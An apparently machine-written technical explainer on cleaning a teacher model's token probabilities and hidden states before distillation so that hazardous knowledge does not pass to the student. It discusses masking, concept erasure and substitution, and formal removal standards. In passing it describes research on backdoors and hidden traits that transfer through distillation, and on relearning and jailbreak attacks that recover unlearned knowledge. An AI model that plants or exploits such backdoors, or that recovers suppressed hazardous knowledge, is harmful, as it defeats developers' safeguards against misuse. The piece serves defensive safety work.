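# Sanitizing Teacher Probabilities and Hidden States Before Distillation

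## What a student copies from its teacher, and where the signal can be cleaned

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the aim is usually a cheap model that performs better than it would have after training on text alone. AI companies routinely use the technique. Google DeepMind, for instance, trained every model in the open-weight Gemma 3 family with distillation, according to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

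Distillation raises a safety problem when the teacher has hazardous knowledge, such as how to produce a dangerous pathogen. To keep this knowledge from the student, a developer can remove hazardous documents from the student's training text. But the student also trains on numbers that the teacher computes from the text with all of its knowledge intact. A developer could try to clean these numbers by deleting tokens from the teacher's predictions, erasing directions from its internal activations, or switching to a safer teacher wherever the text touches a dangerous subject. How completely any of these methods can work depends on what the numbers contain.

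### Logits, softmax and the loss at one position

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{u\in V}\exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau=1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that unlikely tokens count for more.

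In logit distillation, the student trains to match this distribution. The standard measure of mismatch is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $p_t$ for the teacher's distribution at position $t$ and $q_t$ for the student's, both at temperature $\tau$. The loss at that position is

$$\ell_t=\tau^2\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

The loss is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Because $p_t(v)$ multiplies each term, the penalty is largest where the student gives low probability to a token that the teacher gives high probability. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the gradients from shrinking as the temperature rises. Developers average the loss over positions and often mix it with the ordinary next-token loss. For example, *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight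 of $\alpha$ on the KL term and $1-\alpha$ on the next-token loss.

At $\tau=1$, the derivative of $\ell_t$ with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ is $q_t(v)-p_t(v)$. Each position therefore yields a separate correction for every token in the vocabulary, which is 151,936 tokens for Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. Ordinary training on text has a derivative of the same form, but with $p_t$ replaced by a vector that is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token.

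### What the distribution adds to the text

Suppose a harmless sentence about laboratory work begins "the technician then added the", and the next word in the corpus is "buffer". Ordinary training pushes the student towards "buffer" and away from all other words, without distinguishing among them. Distillation instead gives the student the teacher's probability for each word as a target. The teacher might put 60% on "buffer", 15% on "sample", and small amounts on a few reagents that make sense only in a procedure the corpus never mentions.

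*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) illustrates the general point with handwritten digits. For one image of a 2, a teacher may assign a probability of $10^{-6}$ to the class "3" and $10^{-9}$ to the class "7", while for another 2 the values are reversed. Both images have the same label, so only the small probabilities show which 2 looks more like a 3.

Hinton and colleagues then left every 3 out of the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the probability that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors occurred because the student's learned bias for the class "3" was much too low. When they raised that bias by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. When the training images contained only 7s and 8s,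 a similar correction cut the error rate over all ten digits from 47.3% to 13.2%. They used the test set to choose both corrections, so the figures are somewhat optimistic, but changing a bias can't teach a student what a 3 looks like. The student had therefore learned to recognize 3s even though its training images included none. Recognizing digits is very different from knowing hazardous biology, and nobody in this experiment was trying to hide the 3s, since the teacher's output included a probability for that class throughout.

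More recent work compares the two channels in language models. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then distilled them on prompts from Dolly, an instruction dataset. The student's data contained no examples of the backdoor. A Gemma student that matched the teacher's distribution refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. The same student trained on the teacher's sampled answers refused 1.5%, no more than before. Knowledge of benchmark questions, by contrast, passed through both channels about equally well on Dolly, with an average gain of 4.81 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. That gain is only about ten of the 198 questions in the GPQA subset they used, but a student whose teacher had no benchmark training showed no such gain on the same prompts. Hazardous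 knowledge is arguably more like benchmark knowledge than like a backdoor. If so, training on sampled text instead would be a weaker safeguard than the backdoor result suggests.

The timing of distillation also seems to affect how much factual knowledge the probabilities pass on. He et al. found that in a student starting from random weights, moderate forward-KL distillation gave better factual recall than ordinary training. In a student already trained on 4 trillion tokens, no distillation setting beat ordinary training on factual recall, although reasoning still improved. They attribute this to the teacher's confidence. By the end of ordinary pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher's distribution was most concentrated and only 5% of those on which it was most spread out, so the facts still missing were the ones for which the teacher gave the weakest signal.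 The tests used trivia questions. If technical hazards behave like obscure trivia, distillation late in training would transfer them slowly. That is somewhat reassuring, but the teachers worth worrying about are presumably confident about the hazard.

### Hidden states as a second channel

Between its input and its logits, a language model computes a vector for each token at each layer. These vectors are its hidden states, or activations. In feature distillation, the student trains to reproduce some of them. The two models usually differ in width, so the developer adds a learned matrix that maps the student's vectors into the teacher's space. Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, used the squared-error form:

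$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hid}}=\mathrm{MSE}\left(H^{S}W,\;H^{T}\right)$$

Here $H^S$ holds the student's hidden states, with one row of width $d'$ per token. The matrix $H^T$ holds the teacher's hidden states, with rows of width $d$, and $W$ is a $d'\times d$ matrix that trains along with the student.

The main alternative to squared error is a cosine loss, which compares only the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. *MTA* (2026) combines it with a linear map like $W$ and gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the teacher. For vectors of length one, the two losses differ only by a constant factor, because the squared distance is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) uses squared error but normalizes the activations first, since a teacher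 with more layers builds up larger activations than its student can naturally match. The teacher's hidden vectors had 2,560 entries, and the students' had 640 and 1,152.

Hidden states are harder to clean than probabilities because their entries have no labels. Entry 40,000 of a probability vector belongs to a known token, and a developer can delete it. A hidden state is a list of numbers in which any concept may be spread over many entries, so the developer has to locate the concept before removing it.

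Feature distillation also matters less in practice, at least for now. Guigon and colleagues ran what is, to their knowledge, the first open study of it in pre-training for models that generate text, and it did not consistently beat logit distillation on downstream tasks. It seems that a developer who worries about hidden states can leave them out and lose little.

### What pipelines actually store

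Running a large teacher alongside the student takes a lot of compute, so developers often run the teacher once and save its outputs. Full distributions are too big to save. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing them for 1 trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3. Developers therefore save a small part of each distribution.

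One way to store less of the teacher's output is to keep only the $k$ most probable tokens. Guigon and colleagues give 128 as a typical $k$ for a vocabulary of about 256,000. Another way is to sample tokens in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind sampled 256 logits per position this way, set the probability of every other token to zero and rescaled the sampled tokens' probabilities to sum to one. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pre-training method. Hidden states can't be shortened in either way, so Guigon and colleagues had to store whole vectors, which is one reason they used a single layer.

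How few tokens are enough seems to depend on the model and how it is trained. Anshumann and colleagues found that a student pre-trained on the teacher's top 12 tokens did worse than one with no teacher, because truncation makes the student overconfident in the tokens that remain. A random sample of about 12 tokens matched full distillation. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) kept only the top 15 of Qwen3's 151,936 tokens and saw no drop on their main benchmark. However, their students had already finished pre-training and were learning from reasoning traces, and their loss function rescaled the student's distribution to the same 15 tokens. In a second model family, Nemotron Nano, they needed about 131 tokens, because with fewer the student failed to close its reasoning section.

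Deleting tokens and rescaling the remaining probabilities is thus already routine, and developers could add a safety filter to this step with little extra work. Truncation alone gives no protection, because it selects tokens by probability and so keeps a hazardous token exactly when the teacher is confident in it.

### Sanitization

Let $s_t$ be the teacher's signal at position $t$, whether a probability vector, a hidden state or both, and let $x_{<t}$ be the text so far. Sanitization is a function $g$ that a developer applies before the student's loss uses the signal:

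$$\tilde{s}_t=g(s_t,\,x_{<t})$$

The student then trains to match $\tilde{s}_t$ instead of $s_t$. The function may delete parts of the signal, transform it, or replace it with another model's output, so long as the purpose is to remove hazardous content.

The idea has a direct precedent in fairness research. The language model BERT prefers "he" to "she" in the blank of "___ is a doctor". *Fair Distillation* (Delobelle and Berendt, 2022) replaces both probabilities with their mean before computing the distillation loss. Delobelle and Berendt started the student from random weights so that it would not pick up the unwanted correlations from its initialization. They also kept an ordinary loss on the uncorrected text. This shows a limit of the definition, because $g$ does not affect any part of training that bypasses the teacher.

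Screening the text decides which documents the student reads, while sanitization changes what the teacher contributes on the documents that remain. The safety filtering in both Gemma reports is a form of screening. Sanitization also differs from unlearning, because it aims to stop the student from acquiring unwanted knowledge, while unlearning tries to remove that knowledge from a finished student. Some unlearning methods use distillation, which can make the two hard to tell apart. *DUET* (2026), for example, trains an existing model to match the top logits of a teacher whose prompt steers it away from the unwanted knowledge, and its tests include hazardous knowledge.

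Cleaning the signal also requires access to it. Many closed-model APIs do not expose logits, according to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), so outsiders who train on a closed model's answers have no probability distribution to clean. This leaves the cleaning to the teacher's owner or to anyone working with open weights.

### Three families of proposals

**Masking** removes hazard-linked tokens from the teacher's distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities. Hazard-linked tokens are those that a filter treats as evidence of hazardous content. The method comes from class unlearning and continual learning, where researchers want a classifier to forget some categories while it keeps or gains others. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) masks forgotten classes by setting their logits to minus infinity before the softmax.

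**Concept erasure** looks for a direction in activation space along which a concept can be read linearly, and removes it from the hidden states before the student matches them. The method comes from fairness research, which began by removing a gender axis from word embeddings. Later work, such as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), tries to hide a writer's dialect in representations of tweets. The closest method within distillation is *POUR* (2025), which projects a class out of a teacher's features and trains a student on the result for class unlearning.

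**Substitution** uses the ordinary teacher for most text and switches to a filtered teacher that lacks or suppresses the hazardous knowledge when a classifier flags the context. The method comes from machine unlearning with two models. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) traces one branch of that work to the "Bad Teacher" of Chundawat and colleagues (2023), an incompetent model that supplies the targets on the data to forget. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses an unlearned model as the substitute to teach a randomly initialized student on all of the text.

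### The missing experiment

For an end-to-end test, a developer would sanitize the signal from a teacher with measurable hazardous knowledge, train a student on it, and measure what the student knows. Searches of arXiv in early December 2026 found no such test of token masking or direction erasure in a language model. The searches did not cover developers' websites or the news, and companies may have run unpublished tests.

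*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment on masking. It studies subliminal learning, the transfer of a teacher's trait through data with no semantic relation to it. The teacher had learned an arbitrary numerical function. The researchers removed digits and task-related words from the training text and the teacher's top 32 tokens, then rescaled the remaining probabilities. The student's predictions still explained 38% of the variance in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The predictions of a student trained on sampled tokens explained none. Teacher and student started from the same base model, which matters a good deal for this kind of transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar but weaker effect with a preference for bears. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the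 loss sharply reduced the transfer, but not to the baseline.

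## What complete removal would mean

In the masking experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a second student, trained on a different numerical function, had a lower average error than the best linear fit (3.24 against 3.32), so it had learned more than a linear trend. Research on unlearning, privacy and fairness offers several standards for whether a masked signal like this counts as clean, and a filter can meet one but fail another.

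### Hazardous knowledge as a variable

Information theory measures dependence between quantities that could have turned out differently. A teacher's knowledge of a pathogen is fixed, so a signal can't depend on it in this sense until someone specifies an alternative. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, specify alternatives for single facts. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 but could have been founded in 1949. By their definition, an unlearning method has removed the date only if the resulting weights would not differ predictably had the date been 1949. They apply this definition only to facts that nobody could realistically guess from other knowledge.

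For a whole body of knowledge, the natural alternative is a teacher that never saw the documents. Let $D$ be the teacher's training data and $H$ the hazardous part of it. Toss a fair coin $Z$. If $Z=1$, the developer trains the teacher on $D$. If $Z=0$, the developer uses the same procedure on $D\setminus H$, which gives the counterfactual teacher. The chosen teacher then processes the student's text, and the same filter $g$ cleans the result. Write $\tilde S$ for everything the student receives from the teacher over the whole training run. The leakage is the mutual information

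$$I(Z;\tilde S)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid \tilde S)$$

where $H(\cdot)$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the coin before and after someone sees the signal. Leakage lies between 0 and 1 bit. It is zero exactly when the signal has the same distribution under both teachers, in which case nobody can guess the coin better than half the time.

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning through a similar game. An adversary receives either an unlearned model or a "mirror" model retrained without the data, and the method succeeds if the adversary is only negligibly better than chance at telling which one it has. Real pairs of teachers also exist. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on filtered data and others on unfiltered.

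The coin is a crude measure because an observer can sometimes guess it from a difference between the teachers, regardless of what a student could learn from that difference. If leaving out $H$ made the teacher slightly less likely to predict "buffer", for example, an observer might guess the coin from that alone. Independence from $Z$ is therefore stricter than safety requires. Deeb and Roger's version comes closer to measuring the knowledge itself, but a developer would need an altered corpus for every fact.

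### Five standards

1. *Token removal.* The cleaned distribution gives no probability to any token on a list $L$ of hazard-linked tokens, so $\sum_{v\in L}\tilde p_t(v)=0$ at every position.
2. *Guardedness.* No predictor in a stated class $\mathcal V$ recovers the concept from the signal better than a constant guess. Linear guardedness is the case where $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictors.
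3. *Independence.* The signal has the same distribution whichever teacher produced it: $I(Z;\tilde S)=0$.
4. *Student equivalence.* The student is indistinguishable from one that learned from the counterfactual teacher through the same filter. The comparison may cover outputs alone or the weights as well.
5. *Relearning parity.* When someone fine-tunes the student on the hazardous material, it reaches a given level of ability no faster than a model that never saw this material.

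Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give guardedness a formal measure. For a signal $X$ and a concept $Y$, they define

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

where each term is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in $\mathcal V$ can achieve, without the signal in the first term and with it in the second. Guardedness means that the difference is zero. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information, so guarding $Z$ against all predictors is the same as independence.

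### How the standards come apart

In the earlier example of the technician who "added the" next thing, suppose the ordinary teacher gives 20% to a hazard-linked reagent, 60% to "buffer" and 20% to "sample", while the counterfactual teacher gives 0%, 70% and 30%. Masking the reagent and rescaling changes the ordinary teacher's prediction to 75% for "buffer" and 25% for "sample", which still differs from the counterfactual teacher's. Conversely, a counterfactual teacher's signal can fail token removal even though the teacher has no hazardous training to leak. It will sometimes predict a word like "toxin" because the word is common in ordinary medicine.

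A signal can also be guarded and still depend on $Z$. Suppose the signal is two bits, each a fair coin toss on its own, that always match if $Z=0$ and always differ if $Z=1$. No linear predictor of $Z$ achieves a lower log loss than a constant guess, but a network with one hidden layer can recover $Z$ perfectly, and the student is a much larger network than that. Xu and colleagues give the extreme case of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, but almost none that an ordinary language-processing model can use.

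Guardedness also depends on the choice of concept. Researchers usually train a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) to predict something about the text, such as its subject, rather than which teacher processed it. A counterfactual teacher's hidden states presumably still encode that a passage is about pathogens, so they would fail guardedness for the subject even though the teacher never trained on the hazardous documents.

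A student can match the counterfactual student even if the signal is not independent. For instance, the teachers' predictions might differ by less than the numerical precision of the student's training, so rounding removes the difference.

Matching outputs is also a weaker test of removal than it sounds. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that a model can agree with a retrained model on every output in the dataset while its hidden representations have a different distribution. For example, multiplying every hidden vector by an invertible matrix and building the inverse into the final layer leaves the outputs the same. Feature distillation from such a model trains the student on the hidden vectors, which the output comparison did not check.

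Matching outputs also doesn't guarantee that a model will relearn removed knowledge as slowly as one that never had it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes training a small model on English and Korean, then training it to copy the outputs of an English-only model. The difference between their outputs fell almost to zero, but during fine-tuning the first model still picked up Korean much faster than the English-only model did.

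Slow relearning can also hide exposure to the removed data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the pre-training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters, but periodically trained it to predict some of those documents badly. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring this model to the loss of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained only on filtered data. The suppressed model therefore passed the relearning standard by a factor of 20, even though it had seen medical text throughout its training. It was also far from equivalent to the filtered model, with much higher loss on medical questions before the attack.

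### The argument from the data-processing inequality

The case that sanitization can be complete has two premises:

- **P1:** Hazardous knowledge reaches the student only through the cleaned signal.
- **P2:** The cleaned signal is independent of the hazardous knowledge.
- **Conclusion:** The student gains none of it.

The step to the conclusion is the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase its information about something else. Let $\theta$ be the student's final weights, and hold the student's text fixed. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split the same quantity:

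$$I(Z;\tilde S)+I(Z;\theta\mid\tilde S)=I(Z;\theta)+I(Z;\tilde S\mid\theta)$$

Given the signal, the weights depend only on the text and on random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. By P1, none of these depends on the coin, so $I(Z;\theta\mid\tilde S)=0$. The last term can't be negative. Therefore

$$I(Z;\theta)\le I(Z;\tilde S)$$

and by P2 the right-hand side is zero. Xu and colleagues state the inequality for fixed functions. Student training isn't a fixed function, but the proof in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also covers processing that uses independent randomness.

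If the premises hold, no architecture, loss function or amount of compute would let the student recover the coin. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, call zero mutual information "perfect privacy" and point out that limits of this kind hold for every algorithm. The premises also imply student equivalence, in weights as well as outputs. Relearning parity with the counterfactual student follows, because two sets of weights with the same distribution respond to the same fine-tuning in the same way.

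Linear guardedness gives no such guarantee. Xu and colleagues show that computation, such as decrypting a message, can create *usable* information, and training a student is a computation. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) may have seen this happen in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. When they tried to tell whether a particular example had been in a teacher's training data, attacking the student worked better than attacking the teacher's predictions on the student's data. The student can't contain more information about the teacher than those predictions do, so the researchers conclude that training made the information easier to extract.

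### Other routes into the student

P1 fails most clearly when the student inherits the teacher's weights. If a developer makes the student by pruning the teacher, the starting weights depend on the coin and can retain hazardous knowledge no matter how clean the signal is. The model that quickly relearned Korean is an example, because its weights came from training on Korean. When the same researchers trained a randomly initialized student on the same outputs, it relearned Korean about as fast as the English-only model.

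Teacher and student may instead both descend from a base model that predates the hazardous training. The base model's weights don't depend on the coin, so P1 still holds. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that hidden traits pass most consistently between models derived from the same model. Common ancestry seems to help a student exploit any dependence the filter leaves, so it matters more that P2 holds.

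Knowledge can also bypass the filter through other loss terms. If a developer cleans the logits but also trains the student on raw hidden states, those states belong in $\tilde S$. Text that the teacher wrote or selected also belongs there, because it depends on the coin.

If hazardous documents slip past the screening of the independent text, the student learns from them through the ordinary next-token loss, whichever teacher it has. $I(Z;\theta)$ can therefore be zero while the student is dangerous. Jagielski and colleagues found that when teacher and student trained on the same images, changing the balance between distillation and ordinary loss made little difference to how well they could detect those images, presumably because an image could reach the student by either route.

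The student may also work out hazardous knowledge for itself. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it. A student that knows enough benign chemistry might fill in a missing step in a similar way. Naming a famous city from its distances is much easier than reconstructing a laboratory protocol, so the experiment shows that this kind of inference is possible but not how difficult a problem it can solve.

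The mathematics still holds if the student learns hazardous knowledge from leftover text or infers it from benign facts. But the conclusion is only that the student gains nothing from the *teacher's* hazardous training. Whether the student is safe depends on how capable the counterfactual student would be. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model, and they classify work on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as capability suppression. A developer who worries about misuse needs both unlearning and suppression, since a student can match the counterfactual student and still answer dangerous questions.

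### What filters leave in the signal

P2 is harder to defend, because independence rules out any dependence on the coin, while filters act only on listed tokens, chosen directions or flagged contexts. Masking sets the probabilities of the listed tokens to zero but keeps the relative odds of all the others, which may still differ between the two teachers, as in the "buffer" example. Erasing a direction removes a linear trace of a concept but can leave nonlinear ones. Substitution still uses the ordinary teacher in any context the classifier doesn't flag.

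Unflagged contexts can matter a good deal. In one test, Jagielski and colleagues used a student's predictions on ten images to tell, with 73% accuracy, whether a different image, a photograph of a red parrot, had been in the teacher's training data. The student had never trained on the parrot photograph. Only two of the ten images showed birds, so a filter that looked for birds would have missed most of them. The rest were mostly pictures with similar red hues, which the teacher was more likely to mistake for birds after training on the parrot.

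The attack detects one memorized image in a classifier, which is much less than a transferable skill. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked distilled students of a small language model and found that many training examples were nearly as exposed as in the teacher. They didn't run the attack that uses only the teacher's predictions on text, because it takes too much compute. Still, the parrot shows that a teacher's training can leave traces on unrelated inputs, and that weak traces can add up. A difference too small to notice at one position may be easy to detect over billions of tokens, so P2 has to hold for the whole run.

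A developer could satisfy P2 trivially by sending the student a constant, but exact independence can make the signal much less useful.

### What each measurement can miss

Token removal is the easiest standard to check because the developer can add up the exact probability of the listed tokens at each position. The total excludes any synonyms, word pieces or codes missing from the list. A lower total also isn't always better. Yoon and colleagues make this point about scores on forgotten questions, because a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, while a model that refuses everything scores near zero without resembling the retrained model.

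To test guardedness, the developer trains probes from the stated class. A successful probe shows that the information is present, although the student may never use it. If a probe fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a linear probe tests only whether information is linearly decodable, while a more expressive probe may give a better estimate of whether it is present. A probe may also be applied to the wrong activations. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous prompts. Probes on those activations do poorly, yet jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

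Independence can't be tested directly. Xu and colleagues note that mutual information is notoriously difficult to estimate in high dimensions, but that the information usable by a sufficiently simple class of predictors can be estimated with statistical guarantees. In practice, a developer can refute independence by finding one predictor that guesses the coin better than chance, but can't confirm it by failing to find one. For example, the first version of Jagielski and colleagues' attack on the teacher's predictions did no better than chance. The attack worked only after they looked at the logit for the teacher example's label and kept the ten most informative predictions.

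Student equivalence requires a comparison with a retrained model, which *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes as the field's de facto gold standard. One retrained model isn't enough, because two training runs on the same data differ. Yong and colleagues therefore trained ten image classifiers without one class and used the variation among them as a baseline for comparison. They compared hidden representations with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotation and scale. On images of the missing class, another retrained model scored 0.800 on average against the ten. Both versions of *POUR*, the projection method, cut accuracy on the class to almost zero but scored only about 0.63. The original model, before any unlearning, scored 0.58.

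Yong and colleagues treat a model outside the normal range as inconsistent with retraining, but they do not treat falling inside the range as proof of consistency. Retraining ten image classifiers also takes little compute, whereas retraining ten frontier language models would take a great deal, and a full test of distillation would require training a student for each teacher.

A relearning test measures how much of a removed ability fine-tuning restores. It needs a control, because a model with good general features may learn a new subject quickly without ever having seen it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) therefore separates an image classifier's total recoverability from its excess over a matched model that never saw the class, since only the excess points to leftover knowledge.

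Practice with the format can also speed up relearning. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) controls for this by giving a model a competing wrong answer in the same slot. The model relearned old facts faster than it learned new ones, by 0.177 nats on the paper's measure. Practice with a wrong answer gave essentially no advantage, so the savings came from the content rather than the format.

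Even with a control, the result depends on the task. *UNO* (2025) reports that in relearning attacks on image generators, every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than a retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. The choice of attack matters too, so Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest on each model. Their suppressed model took far longer to reach the target loss on medical papers than one trained with token-level filtering, but by the end of the attack it had lost its advantage on medical questions.

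Deeb and Roger propose a test that doesn't rely on speed. They fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the removed facts, then ask it about others that can't be inferred from the first set. Any improvement must come from knowledge already in the weights. With 628 facts for training and 157 for testing, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tried on knowledge from pre-training. The same test would suit a distilled student, at least for separate facts. Hazardous skills are harder to test this way because practicing one part of a procedure may well teach another.

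## Masking and rescaling the teacher's token probabilities

Masking needs no retraining and no access to the teacher's internals, and a developer can easily check that the forbidden tokens are gone. How much hazardous knowledge masking removes depends on how the student's loss handles the missing probabilities and how well a list of tokens can describe a hazard.

### The operation

The developer first chooses a list $L$ of hazard-linked tokens. Write $p(L)$ for the total probability that the teacher gives to the list at some position. The developer sets the logit of every listed token to minus infinity and then runs the softmax. Since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, the listed tokens get probability zero and drop out of the denominator. Every other token gets

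$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{p(v)}{1-p(L)},\qquad v\notin L$$

A developer who has stored probabilities instead of logits can delete the listed entries and divide the rest by $1-p(L)$, with the same result.

Suppose that after "the technician then added the" the teacher gives 0.50 to "buffer", 0.20 to "sample", 0.15 to "water", and 0.10 and 0.05 to two hazardous reagents. The reagents' total probability is $p(L)=0.15$, so masking them and dividing the other three values by 0.85 gives 0.588, 0.235 and 0.176. This preserves the ratio between any two remaining tokens, so "buffer" is still 2.5 times as likely as "sample".

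On most text $p(L)$ is tiny and masking changes almost nothing, but it changes the targets drastically where the teacher puts most of its probability on hazardous tokens. If $p(L)=0.99$, the division multiplies every remaining probability by 100, so a token with a teacher probability of 0.6% gets a target of 60%. If all the probability is on listed tokens, nothing is left to rescale and the developer has to skip the position. This can easily happen when the pipeline has stored only a few tokens per position.

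The order of masking and truncation affects how many tokens remain at each position. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* removed animal names before choosing the teacher's top 10 tokens, so other tokens took their places. Dubiński and colleagues took the top 32 first and then removed the forbidden ones, which leaves fewer than 32 at some positions. A developer who has already discarded the rest of the distribution can only mask after truncation.

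### Conditioning on a harmless answer

*Learning with Unlearning* gives the rescaled numbers an exact meaning. They are the teacher's probabilities conditional on the answer lying outside the list:

$$\tilde p(v)=p(v\mid x_{<t},\,v\notin L)$$

Masking removes the deleted classes' share of the teacher's output but not the influence of their training data, as the paper points out about its own teacher. Similarly, an expert told that the next word is neither of the two reagents would still use everything she knows to choose among the other words, and someone who had never studied the subject might choose differently. The paper's method therefore deletes knowledge by resetting some weights and running gradient ascent on others, and uses the masked teacher only to repair the resulting damage, with data that the model should retain. A developer who sanitizes logits before distillation would instead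 be relying on masking to remove the knowledge.

Image classifiers show how far conditioning can be from never having learned. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained a classifier without any pictures of automobiles and found that it mostly called automobiles trucks. Rescaling the original model's probabilities does not reproduce this, because retrained models favor similar classes more strongly than proportional rescaling predicts. The researchers therefore tilt the masked distribution:

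$$q^*(v)=\frac{\tilde p(v)\,\exp(\beta s_v)}{\sum_{u\notin L}\tilde p(u)\,\exp(\beta s_u)}$$

Here $s_v$ measures how similar class $v$ is to the removed class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. Setting $\beta=0$ gives plain masking. To test the result, they trained a simple classifier to recognize trucks from the model's truck logit alone, then measured how many automobiles it accepted as trucks. It accepted 90.1% of automobiles for retrained models, 83.6% for a model trained on the tilted targets, and between 6.5% and 76.7% for ten other unlearning methods.

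The tilt would bring a masked language model closer to the counterfactual teacher, but it would also move probability onto the permitted tokens that most resemble the forbidden ones. In chemistry, these may well be related reagents that the list missed.

### Zero target or restricted softmax

After masking the teacher, the developer still has to decide what the loss should do with the student's probabilities for the listed tokens. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, split the KL divergence in a way that makes the choice clear. Let $q$ be the student's distribution and $q(L)$ the probability that it gives to the list. Let $\hat q(v)=q(v)/(1-q(L))$ be the student's own distribution after masking. With a masked teacher, their formula becomes

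$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,q)=-\log\bigl(1-q(L)\bigr)+\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat q)$$

If the developer compares the masked teacher with the student's full distribution, both terms apply and the listed tokens have a *zero target*. The first term is positive whenever the student gives these tokens any probability, so training pushes their logits down.

If the developer instead computes the student's softmax over only the retained tokens (a *restricted softmax*), the first term disappears. The listed logits no longer appear in the loss, so their gradient is zero. They can still drift because training changes weights that they share with other logits.

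The table continues the example with a student that gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.26, 0.02 and 0.02. Each entry is the target minus the student's probability, so training raises a token's logit when its entry is positive.

| Token | Ordinary distillation | Zero target | Restricted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| buffer | +0.100 | +0.188 | +0.172 |
| sample | −0.100 | −0.065 | −0.077 |
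| water | −0.110 | −0.084 | −0.094 |
| first reagent | +0.080 | −0.020 | 0 |
| second reagent | +0.030 | −0.020 | 0 |

Both losses stop the teacher from directly raising the student's probabilities for the reagents. A zero target also trains the student to avoid the listed words, even in a hospital leaflet where "toxin" would be the right word. This suppresses the output, but a low logit can hide knowledge the student still has. Hinton and colleagues, for example, got their student to recognize nearly all 3s by raising a single bias. The suppression is also limited to what the training text covers. Dubiński and colleagues describe a zero target for every token containing a digit, yet their student answered every test prompt from the hidden task in digits.

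A restricted softmax has the opposite weakness, because its loss doesn't determine how likely the listed tokens should be relative to the rest. Adding the same amount to all the retained logits leaves the loss unchanged, so a student trained on this loss alone would produce the listed tokens at an arbitrary rate. If the developer also uses the ordinary next-token loss, the student learns the rate from the screened text, such as how often "toxin" appears in harmless medical writing. This seems closer to what a counterfactual student would learn, so a restricted softmax is probably the better choice when the text is well screened.

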